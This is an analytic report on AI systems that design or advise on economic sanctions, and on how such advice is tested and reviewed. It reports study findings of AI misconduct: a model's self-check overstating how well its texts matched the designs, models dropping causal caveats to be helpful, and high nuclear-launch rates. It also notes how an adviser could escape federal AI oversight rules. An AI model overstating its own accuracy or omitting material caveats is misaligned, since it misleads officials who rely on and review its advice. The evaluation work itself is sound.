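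The 0.616 also doesn't measure the effect of shifting costs alone, because the two designs differ in timing, in the part of society they press on and in how the pressure spreads, as well as in who pays. A fairer test would change only who pays and hold the other five choices fixed. The 972 designs contain 324 such sets of three, so the researchers could easily report how large a penalty would change the winner in each.

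*(Trade) War and Peace* (De Souza, Hu and colleagues, 2023) models which tariffs on Russia best balance the sender's own income against Russia's losses, using several values for how much the sender would pay to cause those losses. If the sender would pay $0.10 for each dollar Russia loses, the best policy is a tariff of about 20% on all products. If it would pay $0.70 or more, the best policy is an embargo on Russian mining and energy products, with high tariffs on the rest.

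That model counts harm to Russia as a gain, so even whether harm counts for or against a policy is a choice. The results also depend on whose losses count. When de Souza and colleagues valued only sanctioned oligarchs' losses, again at $0.10 per dollar, the best tariffs on mining and energy rose above 80%.

Under the Council of the EU's basic principles (2004), by contrast, sanctions should minimize humanitarian harm to people who are not targeted. An adviser for the EU would therefore need to count those people's losses against a design. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model searches for tax rates in a simulated society and is scored on the welfare of the simulated people, whereas the USC system includes the population only as a channel for pressure.

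The alternative to a penalty is a hard limit on harm. Morgan and Xia also use a threshold, but theirs is the minimum fall in the target's welfare that the sender wants. In their analysis, a sender that has to compete with Russia for the support of India and China can't cut Russian welfare by between 0.5% and 1.25%, though it can achieve slightly larger cuts. A system with a hard limit on harm therefore can't assume that a looser target is always easier to meet.

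### What the written policies leave out

Officials would probably read the policy text and not the six settings behind it. Gurney and colleagues tested how much of a design can be recovered from the text. Language models wrote 11,664 policy instruments, 12 per design, set in a fictional world. Other models then read each text without seeing the original design and tried to identify the six settings.

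They recovered 76.0% of the individual choices, but all six in only 19.9% of the texts. Random guessing would recover about 32% of the choices and all six about once in a thousand texts, so the descriptions carry a lot of information. If each choice independently had a 76% chance of being recovered, all six would be recovered in about 19% of the texts. The actual figure is close to this, so the errors must be spread across most of the texts. The researchers counted 142 failed or unreadable answers as complete misses, which lowers the results by about one percentage point at most.

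The reading models made errors on both properties that worry the researchers, costs that fall on the target and deniability. When a design put the cost on the target, the models took it to be shared in 20% of cases. They recognised deniable designs as deniable only 53% of the time. If these errors were independent, the models would correctly identify both properties in at most 42% of texts describing a deniable design that puts the cost on the target (0.80 × 0.53).

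A reviewer who saw only the text could therefore approve a policy in the belief that both countries would share the cost, when the design had put all of it on the target. The reviewer also wouldn't learn that the simulated target had barely changed its behavior, or that a slightly lower-ranked design might have spared the target's population.

Some of the loss comes from vague definitions. In an August version of the paper, the researchers tried the method on nine texts, using the same model as writer and reader. The reader needed a rule for judging deniability, so the researchers told it to count an explicit demand from the sender against deniability. The reader then classified all three immigration offers as deniable because they made no explicit demand, although their designs specified only that the source was obscured. The researchers now want definitions with observable markers for each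 option. Clearer definitions would also help reviewers, but they wouldn't make a writer mention a cost it had left out.

The same trial is a reason not to rely on the writing model to check its own texts. The model's own report showed a match on all 54 choices, while the blind reading recovered 41. A developer could instead attach the original six settings to every policy text, which would take almost no effort and keep the information about who pays.

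### Whether filtering is enough

Gurney and colleagues defend the system by saying that its outputs are hypotheses for people to filter, not recommendations to carry out. They write that anyone using it in practice should add explicit legal and ethical constraints. In their ethics section they call the framework "analytic, not prescriptive", but in their introduction they describe its intended use as "prescriptive", to compare candidate policies before deployment. If officials use it that way, they will be choosing from a ranking that ignores harm.

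Filtering could work quite well at the present scale. Rejecting every design that puts the cost on the target would remove 324 designs and leave 648, and rejecting every deniable design as well would leave 432. The paper's longer list of eleven choices would give 559,872 combinations, but at the reported speed an ordinary computer could score them all in under a minute. Officials would therefore not have to rely on a shortlist that the optimiser had filled with designs they would reject.

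They would have to filter on the settings, though, because the text often obscures them. The settings are crude. "Target" as the cost bearer could mean a bank's shareholders or patients who can't get medicine, and the filter would treat the two alike. The model would also rank the remaining designs by compliance alone. It would probably rank designs with shared costs above those that put the costs on the sender, for the same reason that it favored putting them on the target.

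The other defence is that the system helps potential targets find their own weaknesses. This is plausible, particularly for democracies, because the model best describes countries with independent firms and civil society. A government could rerun the search with stronger resistance or faster detection and see which change reduces the sender's score most. But the results would depend on the same uncalibrated numbers, so for now they would be about as unreliable for a defender as for an attacker.

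A defender also has to prove who is responsible. According to the European Parliament's *Economic coercion by third countries*, the EU's anti-coercion law applies when a non-EU country uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to press for a particular choice. It would be hard to show that a deniable measure with no visible demand meets that definition. Investigators might use a list of possible designs to work out what to look for, but they would still need evidence that a foreign government was behind the pressure and evidence of what it wanted.

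## Testing language models that give sanctions advice

An official is more likely to ask a general-purpose chatbot about sanctions than to run a purpose-built optimiser, but few researchers have publicly tested how well language models give sanctions advice. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 records, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 papers that tested AI on statecraft. Seven used games such as Diplomacy, and none of the other five is mainly about sanctions. Governments may run classified tests that such a search would miss.

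The published tests measure things such as how readily a model escalates, how closely its choices match people's, and whether it can predict the direction of an economic effect. None measures whether the advice would have worked. The newest models tested came out in the first half of 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

### Escalation and consistency

The largest test, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, comes from the Washington think tank CSIS and the AI company Scale AI. The researchers wrote 400 multiple-choice scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They then replaced the original "Actor A" and "Actor B" with real countries, which gave 66,473 observations. Sanctions would probably fall under intervention, which includes using economic resources to influence events abroad.

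The first results, from February 2025, cover eight models that are now well out of date. When a scenario offered only force or restraint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time and a Llama 3.1 model about 45%. Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, in *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, rank Llama 8B, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 among the more escalatory models. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports that all eight models recommended escalation more often to the US, Britain and France than to Russia or China. CSIS published a follow-up on the Chinese model DeepSeek in April 2025, but in March 2026 the project's page still used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 as examples.

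A high escalation rate doesn't necessarily mean the advice is bad, since some crises call for a firm response. The difference between countries is also hard to judge, because France and Russia have different allies and options, and a good adviser might tell them different things even in the same scenarios.

In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) ran a tighter test of consistency. Four models scored two proposals from 0 to 100, one for a shared customs platform and one for a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. Only the name of the proposal's foreign supporter changed. GPT-5's scores averaged 80.5 when the supporter was the US, 66.6 when it was China and 63.2 when it was Russia. DeepSeek's scores differed little between supporters when Chupilkin asked only for a number. When he also asked for a short justification, its average for Russian-backed proposals fell from 81.0 to 47.8.

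These averages come from only ten runs per combination, and neither proposal was coercive. A supporter's identity can be relevant, for example if it affects who else will join. But the models applied the discount without being asked to. An official who used one of these models to assess a target's offer to settle might get a lower score because of who made the offer. DeepSeek's results suggest that asking a model for reasons can change its score.

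A model's answers can be consistent but terrible. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested models on nuclear crises in four languages, with 30 runs for each combination of scenario and language. In the "balanced" scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. GPT-5.2 was much more consistent, launching in at least 93% of runs in every scenario and language.

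### Resemblance to human choices

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students who had played four crisis simulations at US universities. Each student group represented one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. Instructors had rated the severity of every option. In the simulation about China and Taiwan, the US menu included both sanctions and controls on chip exports.

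| Economic measure for the US, first round | Severity | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction Chinese Communist Party members | Low | Students, ChatGPT 5.2 |
| Press allies to limit trade with China | Low to medium | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral 3, Qwen 3.5-Plus |
| Cut chip technology exports by 10% | Medium | Gemini 3 |
| Cut chip technology exports by 50% | Medium to high | Grok 4.1 |
| Halt chip technology exports | High | Nobody |

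Across the simulations, the models matched the students' choice in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions and 16% to 33% of second-round ones. Picking at random from three to six options would match 17% to 33% of the time, so the second-round agreement may be no better than chance.

The drop may come from the design of the test rather than from strategy. The students discussed the first-round results before making their second choices, but the published prompt calls for both rounds in a single answer, so the models may have made their second choices without those results. The prompt also had one model decide for every country, while each student group decided only for its own.

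The study has only one student choice for each decision, so it can't show how often two groups of students would have agreed. If they would have agreed only half the time, a model that matched the students' choices 54% of the time would agree with students about as often as students agree with each other. Even a perfect match would show only that the model chooses as students do.

Every model chose more severe actions in the second round, and the students escalated too. Yet when another language model labelled the main argument of each written explanation, the most common was stability and de-escalation, at about a third of each model's total. An official who read only the explanations could easily think the advice was milder than it was.

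### Predicting the direction of an effect

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 10,490 findings from 2,595 studies in leading economics and finance journals. Each question describes a setting, a cause and an outcome, and the model predicts whether the study found a positive, negative, mixed or no significant effect. The best of the 19 models tested were right about 84% of the time.

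The models did worse when they were given a related study with a different result. In a second task, they received one study's finding and had to predict another's. Copying the first result would have been right 70% of the time, and the models averaged 75%. When the two results differed, the average fell to 44%, about 11.5 percentage points lower than without the example, though the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81%. In a small comparison on such cases, three economists scored 47%, and the commercial models scored 36% on the same questions.

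If a prompt describes an embargo that worked, a model may predict that the next one will work too, even if the new target is very different. This is a risk for sanctions advice because officials like to argue from precedent.

The models were worst at predicting findings of no significant effect, getting only 19% of them right. This may be the study's most worrying result for an adviser on sanctions, because sanctions often achieve nothing. The good scores also call for some caution, because the models may have read many of the studies, which date from 1991 to 2025.

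A follow-up, *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), examined 1,056 findings where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. In 878 of them, one side's expectation was correct. Twenty models averaged 70% accuracy when the intervention side was right and 60% when the market side was. Seventeen of the 20 were more accurate when the intervention side was right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate when the market side was.

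Some of the gap may come from the mix of questions. The intervention side was right in 58% of the 878 cases, so a model that favored that side when unsure would do better on those items. The gap was also only one percentage point in trade, the subject closest to sanctions, compared with 20 in healthcare, so these results give little reason to think that models overrate trade restrictions. Both studies test something closer to estimating the economic damage of a sanction than to predicting whether a government will concede.

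### Caution that disappears in practical advice

A model may be able to tell correlation from causation but fail to mention the difference when someone wants a recommendation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested this with six business scenarios. In one, firms that adopted AI had cut their labour costs by 15% on average, although differences in size and industry could explain the result. Half of the prompts asked for an academic analysis of causal relationships in the data, while the other half asked what managers should do and how to present it at a meeting.

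Okumura ran each version ten times on four models, 480 trials in all. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another possible cause.

| Model | Academic prompt | Practical prompt | Practical prompt, after a follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

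In a separate set of runs, Okumura tested a one-sentence follow-up prompt that asked the model to reconsider its judgement from the perspective of causal relationships. The prompt didn't mention any particular flaw in the data.

Almost all the cautious practical answers came from one scenario, whose prompt included the question "How should we judge this?" The prompts for the other five scenarios were requests for help with a proposal or a justification, and only one of the 200 answers to them was cautious.

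The contrast is less surprising than it looks, because the academic prompt all but requested the caution that Okumura was measuring. Still, the practical prompts are much closer to what a busy official would type. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers and was also one of the models tested, although Okumura's own blind grading of 50 answers agreed with it 90% of the time. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with sanctions, but officials can add the follow-up question to their own requests with almost no effort.

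### Why past episodes make a poor test

It is hard to test a model's advice by describing a past dispute, hiding the outcome and comparing the model's recommendation with what happened. Codebooks differ on how disputes ended, there are few episodes of any one kind, and options that no sender has tried have no outcomes to compare. The model's training data also probably includes the outcomes of famous cases, a problem researchers call hindsight leakage.

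Telling a model to forget what it knows doesn't work. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 facts about the US economy on specific dates, such as monthly inflation and share prices. They measured knowledge on 1,340 of these facts, chosen and scored so that guessing would be right about 27% of the time. GPT-5 picked the correct value for 76% of the 1,340. But when the options included a statement about whether it knew the answer, it claimed to know only 38% of the full set. It was right on 61% of the facts it claimed not to know.

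Qian and colleagues then told GPT-5 to assume that it was answering just before the event. The share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed, so the instruction hid the leakage without removing it. Leakage may be even worse in sanctions cases, because far more people have written about the fall of Haiti's General Cédras than about a share's closing price in some month of 2014.

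Developers' stated cutoff dates are not a reliable guide either. Llama 3.3 70B has an official cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy on these facts fell to chance for events after mid-2021. Date filters on web search also let some later material through, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026).

Even a partial memory of the outcome can make a model's forecasts look better than they should. Suppose a target conceded, and a forecast made without leaked information would have given this a 20% chance. The squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the squared error falls to 0.16. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) generalizes this result. Under its model of leakage, half of the leaked signal produces three-quarters of the false improvement.

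Zhang and Stadie also show that testers can't detect leakage just by comparing scores before and after the cutoff. They scored five models only on questions settled after training had ended, so no answer could have leaked. Four of the five still did better on the earlier of these questions, a pattern that auditors take as a sign of leakage. Models legitimately have better information about the period near their cutoff, and that information becomes outdated. Zhang and Stadie offer statistical corrections that use a known cutoff or a comparable model that can't have been trained on the answers. But these corrections need many dated questions, and there are few sanctions episodes. It is simpler to ask about unresolved disputes.

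### Forecasting open episodes

Language models have become good at forecasting ordinary events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a more direct contest, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

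A sanctions test could use the same approach. The tester would list current disputes in which a sender has threatened or imposed sanctions, and write a question for each with a deadline and a clear rule for settling it. One question might be whether the target will release three named prisoners by June 30. The developer would freeze the model version and store its answers with a date. The tester should add each threat to the list on the day the sender makes it, because most concessions in the data described earlier came before any sanction took effect.

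The tester also needs a proper scoring rule, one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they actually believe. The Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes, is a common choice. It is the average of (*o* − *p*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Here is a calculation for four invented episodes:

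| Episode | Forecast of a concession | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat over fishing rules | 60% | Conceded | (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 |
| Threat over farm subsidies | 30% | Refused | (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 |
| Asset freeze over political prisoners | 20% | Refused | (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04 |
| Oil embargo over a border war | 10% | Refused | (0 − 0.1)² = 0.01 |

The errors add up to 0.30, so the Brier score is 0.30 / 4 = 0.075.

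Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that a concession has a 20% chance, reporting 20% gives an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Rounding down to zero would give 0.20, and a safe-looking 50% would give 0.25.

A good score means little by itself because some questions are easy, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) emphasises. If 10% of targets concede, a forecaster who says 10% every time will score about 0.09. That looks better than the 0.101 that GPT-4.5 scored on ForecastBench in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, but it requires no insight into any particular dispute. The fair comparison is with a forecaster who uses the historical rate for the same questions. In the four invented episodes, saying 20% every time would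 score 0.19, so the model's 0.075 would be a real improvement if it held up over many more cases.

Another baseline is the score a model would get by copying an existing forecast. On some ForecastBench questions, the systems receive the current prediction market price, which is already a decent forecast. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that by August 2026, 442 forecasters had done worse than that price and none had reliably beaten it. If a sanctions model can read expert forecasts or market prices, the tester should report how well the model would have done by repeating them.

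The biggest practical problem is that there are too few episodes. Suppose 20% of targets concede, and a skilled model can divide them into two equal groups, one with a 10% chance of conceding and one with a 30% chance. Its expected Brier score is 0.15, compared with 0.16 for a forecaster who always says 20%. A test would need about 470 independent episodes to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Hundreds of sanctions programmes are active, but many share a sender, a target or a war, and most won't be settled within a year. A first round of testing could therefore expose a bad forecaster but would have difficulty identifying a moderately good one.

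### Testing more than the forecast

A forecast is only part of the advice, and the tester can check some of the rest without waiting for outcomes.

One check tests a model on the same case using several codebooks that define success differently. The model would estimate separate probabilities that the target gives way, that it either gives way or negotiates a settlement, and that the sender announces success. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because the second outcome includes the first, so estimates of 30% and then 25% would be a mistake whatever the target does later. Once the dispute ends, coders can settle each question under its own definition, and the tester can see whether the model's score depends on the codebook.

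A tester can change the goal to check whether a model's recommendation depends on it. A model choosing between packages X and Y from the earlier example fails this check if it recommends Y whether officials want a concession or constraint. The tester should also make changes that ought not to matter, such as translating the question or reordering the options, and check that the recommendation stays the same. GPT-5.2's record in the nuclear scenarios shows why both checks are needed, since a model that always gives the same answer would pass the second.

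The test must also let a model earn credit for recommending no sanction. Real cases rarely show that inaction was right, but the tester can invent cases where the numbers determine the best choice, as in the earlier table of three packages. Roughly half of the invented cases should favour a sanction, so that a model can't do well by always advising against one. The set of open disputes should also include some where the sender has considered sanctions but not threatened them.

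To test whether a model is cautious about causal claims, the tester should first request a memo as an official would, and check whether it states what might happen without the sanction. The tester should then ask a direct question, such as the one in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) about what would have happened to an outcome without a given policy. A model that does much better on the direct question can produce the warning but leaves it out of the memo.

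Experts would have to grade the remaining qualities. Pozniak and Sania suggest judging a list of policy options by whether it covers the trade-offs and includes less escalatory alternatives, and whether the options are legally feasible. The graders should see any underlying design as well as the text, since the USC study found that readers often misjudged who would bear the costs. Pozniak and Sania also want testers to compare models with the existing process, including staff working alone and staff working with a model.

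### What the forecasts can't settle

A model can get an excellent Brier score for predicting concessions without accurately estimating how much sanctions change the chance of one. Suppose two models both give a 30% chance of a concession with sanctions, but the first puts the chance without them at 28% and the second at 10%. If the sender imposes sanctions, the tester can score only the 30% forecasts. The two models get the same score, although the first's forecasts imply that sanctions add 2 percentage points to the chance of a concession and the second's imply that they add 20. The tester can score forecasts of what happens without sanctions on disputes where none were imposed, but the selection effects described earlier make those disputes a poor comparison.

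AI systems may also be worse at conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Alexander says they have probably improved, but that nobody has yet measured by how much.

Simulated worlds are a partial solution because a tester can run the same world twice. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) does this with interventions such as a change of government. In a pilot with Claude Opus 4.5, telling the model about a real intervention sharply worsened its forecasts, while an empty "if" clause made almost no difference. Such a test can show whether a model reasons well about interventions in general, but not whether a real cabinet would give in to an oil embargo, because the simulated governments follow rules that programmers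 wrote.

Deadlines also limit the test. Questions that close after six months will miss concessions and civilian harm that take years to appear. Questions with later deadlines would capture more of these effects, but the developer would probably have replaced the model before they closed. Few officials would then still be using the tested model, and the tester could repeat only the quicker checks on its successor.

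## What human reviewers can catch and what they cannot

No test will find every fault in an AI adviser before officials start using it, so governments will probably also want people to check each recommendation. A reviewer can read a memo critically and notice what it leaves out. But some of the most damaging errors are in the data behind the memo, and a reviewer who sees one recommendation at a time is unlikely to find them.

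### Which errors show up in a single memo

| Error | Sanctions example | Can a reviewer of one memo see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing goal | "Tougher measures on Russia", with no indication of whether the aim is a ceasefire or lower oil revenue | Yes, by asking what the measure is for |
| Omitted civilian cost | A ban on dealings with a country's main banks that ignores how its hospitals pay for imported medicine | Yes, by asking who else uses the banks |
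| Illegal measure | A freeze on a businessman's assets under an order that covers only government officials | Yes, by reading the order |
| False fact | A claim that the US has never sanctioned the Russian bank VTB | Yes, by searching the SDN List |
| No "do nothing" option | A ranking of three export bans that never considers leaving trade alone | Yes, by reading the list of options |
| Selection in the training cases | A 20% chance of success for a new threat, learned only from targets that had already defied one | No, because the training cases aren't in the memo |
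| Wrong counterfactual | An estimate of Venezuela's lost oil output that uses Colombia as the comparison | Only if the adviser names the comparison |
| Bias across many decisions | Harsher advice against Asian governments than against European ones for the same conduct | No, because each memo looks reasonable by itself |

Some visible errors are still easy to overlook. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes a standard distinction between errors of commission, when people follow a machine's bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. A reviewer can check a false claim about VTB, but nothing in the memo would lead them to ask about hospitals, so a checklist would help.

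Specialists can also spot exaggeration. The blogger behind Mr. Sanctions asked Claude to separate substance from rhetoric in the official statements on the Iran campaign. Claude gave the published answer after "significant pushback" from the blogger on points it had at first overstated.

Whether a reviewer can spot a bad counterfactual depends on what the adviser discloses. Bahar and colleagues could object to the comparison with Colombia because Weisbrot and Sachs had published it. An official who saw only the estimated loss of oil production could not have checked the comparison behind it.

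Reviewers need many cases to detect bias across decisions. Suppose an adviser recommends an asset freeze in 50% of disputes with Asian governments and in 30% of otherwise similar disputes with European ones. An auditor would need about 93 cases from each region to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. Giving the adviser the same dispute twice and changing only the country would be much quicker, but officials don't normally do that when they approve a memo.

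### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it with a military task. Its 9,000 participants, adults from nine countries, had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer.

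People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make people rely on it more. But the figures include changes in response to correct advice, so they measure reliance rather than error.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while the public hardly distinguished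 between tested and untested advisers.

Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but they were also volunteers and took the survey three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which is probably an overestimate. The number of trials roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who already agreed with the AI and had no answer to change.

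Ignoring a machine can be just as dangerous. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

Advice in the aircraft task is easier to check than a sanctions memo, because in the easier rounds participants could compare the picture with a guide. Studies of doctors using language models are closer to reviewing a memo, since the advice comes as fluent text and the doctors have to weigh evidence. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six invented patients with optional help from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI answers critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six ChatGPT answers.

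The doctors with the flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. Only half of their cases contained errors, so if they did as well as the others on the rest, the bad advice lowered their scores on those cases by about 28 points. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI answer and its sources. The system raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, leading doctors to correct 110 wrong answers but also to abandon 23 right ones.

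Doctors more often gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one when they thought a source supported the AI. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source did, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. But a sanctions memo could easily mislead in the same way. An adviser could recommend the harshest possible embargo and cite Bapat and colleagues' finding that severe costs are associated with success. The citation would be real and relevant, and a reviewer who checked it would still need to know that the study found only a correlation.

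Explaining the AI's advice does not reliably stop reviewers from over-relying on it either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. That condition holds when a reviewer checks whether an order covers a businessman, but not when the question is whether an embargo would change a cabinet's mind.

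The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when each correction took extra work. Officials would probably also reject fewer mistaken recommendations if a form let them approve with one click but required a page of reasons to reject.

### How well officials forecast

Reviewers who distrust an adviser have to rely on their own judgement, which may not be much better than the adviser's. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, asked nearly 2,000 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries to estimate the chance that various statements were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time.

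The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to every question. The statements they considered more likely were more often true, but their overconfidence cancelled out this advantage. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

Most of the questions were about current facts, and the officials answered quickly. They were even more overconfident about future events, although those questions may have been harder. Careful analysis may also do better than quick intuition. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident.

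The officials also tended to overestimate the probability that whatever statement they were given was true. Friedman asked some of them to judge a statement, such as that one armed group had killed more civilians than another, and asked others to judge its opposite. The average probabilities for the two versions should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. An official asked whether an embargo will make a target concede may therefore give too high a probability, and so may a colleague asked whether the target will hold out.

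Spending two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274 (lower is better). That is a good improvement for so little time, but the score is still worse than answering 50% every time would give.

### Why experience may not help

People learn when to distrust a tool by finding out when it was wrong. Participants in the aircraft experiments got immediate feedback in five practice rounds, but sanctions officials may wait years for an outcome and then disagree about what caused it.

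Suppose an AI adviser estimates that targets have a 70% chance of conceding when the true figure is 50%. Officials would need about 44 settled cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. An official who sees five a year would need almost nine years. By then the official will probably have changed jobs and the developer will probably have replaced the model.

Officials may learn little even when the target clearly refuses to concede, because supporters of the sanction can argue that it needs more time or better enforcement. If the target does concede, the adviser will seem to have been right, even if the target would have given way anyway. Friedman cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock showing that experts take full credit for judgements that turn out well and explain away those that turn out badly.

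People who see a tool do well on easy tasks can come to trust it too much on hard ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

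Sanctions officials could come to trust a chatbot in the same way. They can check within minutes whether it has summarised a report correctly or spelled a minister's name right. After a few hundred good summaries, they may also trust its forecast of how the minister will react to an asset freeze, although the summaries are no evidence that the forecast is accurate.

Reviewers may also rely on the same flawed proxy as the adviser. There is little direct evidence on how governments reward sanctions officials, but announcements and new listings are visible immediately, while a change in the target's policy may never come. For example, the Treasury's move to open five more sectors of Iran's economy to sanctions drew attention before OFAC had listed anyone under the new powers. Officials expected to produce announcements have little reason to object when an adviser recommends another one.

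Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to when they share the same incentives. Two people who each miss 30% of errors will both miss only 9% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 30% if they miss the same errors because they report to the same boss and want the same headline. The lack of measurable targets that GAO found makes this worse, because a sceptical reviewer has no agreed standard to point to.

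### What existing checks could stop

| Check | Error it could stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules on AI | An untested system, or one with no stated purpose | Before officials use it, if the rules apply |
| OFAC's review of a listing | False facts and weak legal grounds | Before the listing |
| Humanitarian exemptions | Civilian harm that somebody foresaw | From the first day, if banks and suppliers use them |
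| Licences | Harm that nobody foresaw | Days to months after the sanction starts |
| Expiry dates | Sanctions that no longer have a purpose | Usually after six or twelve months |
| Court review | Illegal measures and poor evidence | Months or years after the sanction starts |
| Inspector general's audits | Missing approvals and records | Often years later |
| GAO audits | Missing goals and targets | Often years later |

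The main federal rules are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo to all agencies. They are strictest for "high-impact" AI. According to the law firm Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025), AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil liberties or human health. According to another law firm's summary, Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, agencies must arrange human oversight of such systems, let the people affected appeal and stop using any system that breaks the rules.

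*U.S. Department of the Treasury Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) sets out how the department will follow these rules. Each bureau first assesses its own systems, and a board of senior leaders can overrule it on whether a system is high-impact. If a system doesn't comply, the Treasury suspends access to it, halts it and fixes the problem. The department doesn't expect to need any waivers. The plan covers AI in general and doesn't mention sanctions.

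An AI sanctions adviser could escape these rules in two ways. An official could describe its memo as one input among many, not a principal basis for the decision. The adviser could also count as part of a national security system, which both of OMB's 2025 AI memos exclude, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*. The Treasury intelligence office that supports OFAC is part of the intelligence community, and OMB leaves that community's AI out of the public inventories.

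An AI adviser excluded from OMB's rules could come under the Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), if the current administration still applies it. The framework sets out prohibited uses, high-impact uses and minimum safeguards.

The AI rules come closest of these checks to catching the hidden errors. On OMB's inventory form, agencies describe the problem a system is meant to solve and the data its developers used to train and evaluate it. For high-impact systems in full use, they also answer a question about independent review. A good reviewer could follow up by asking whether the training data includes threats that worked. But the form has no question about what would have happened without a sanction, so someone could complete it properly without considering that.

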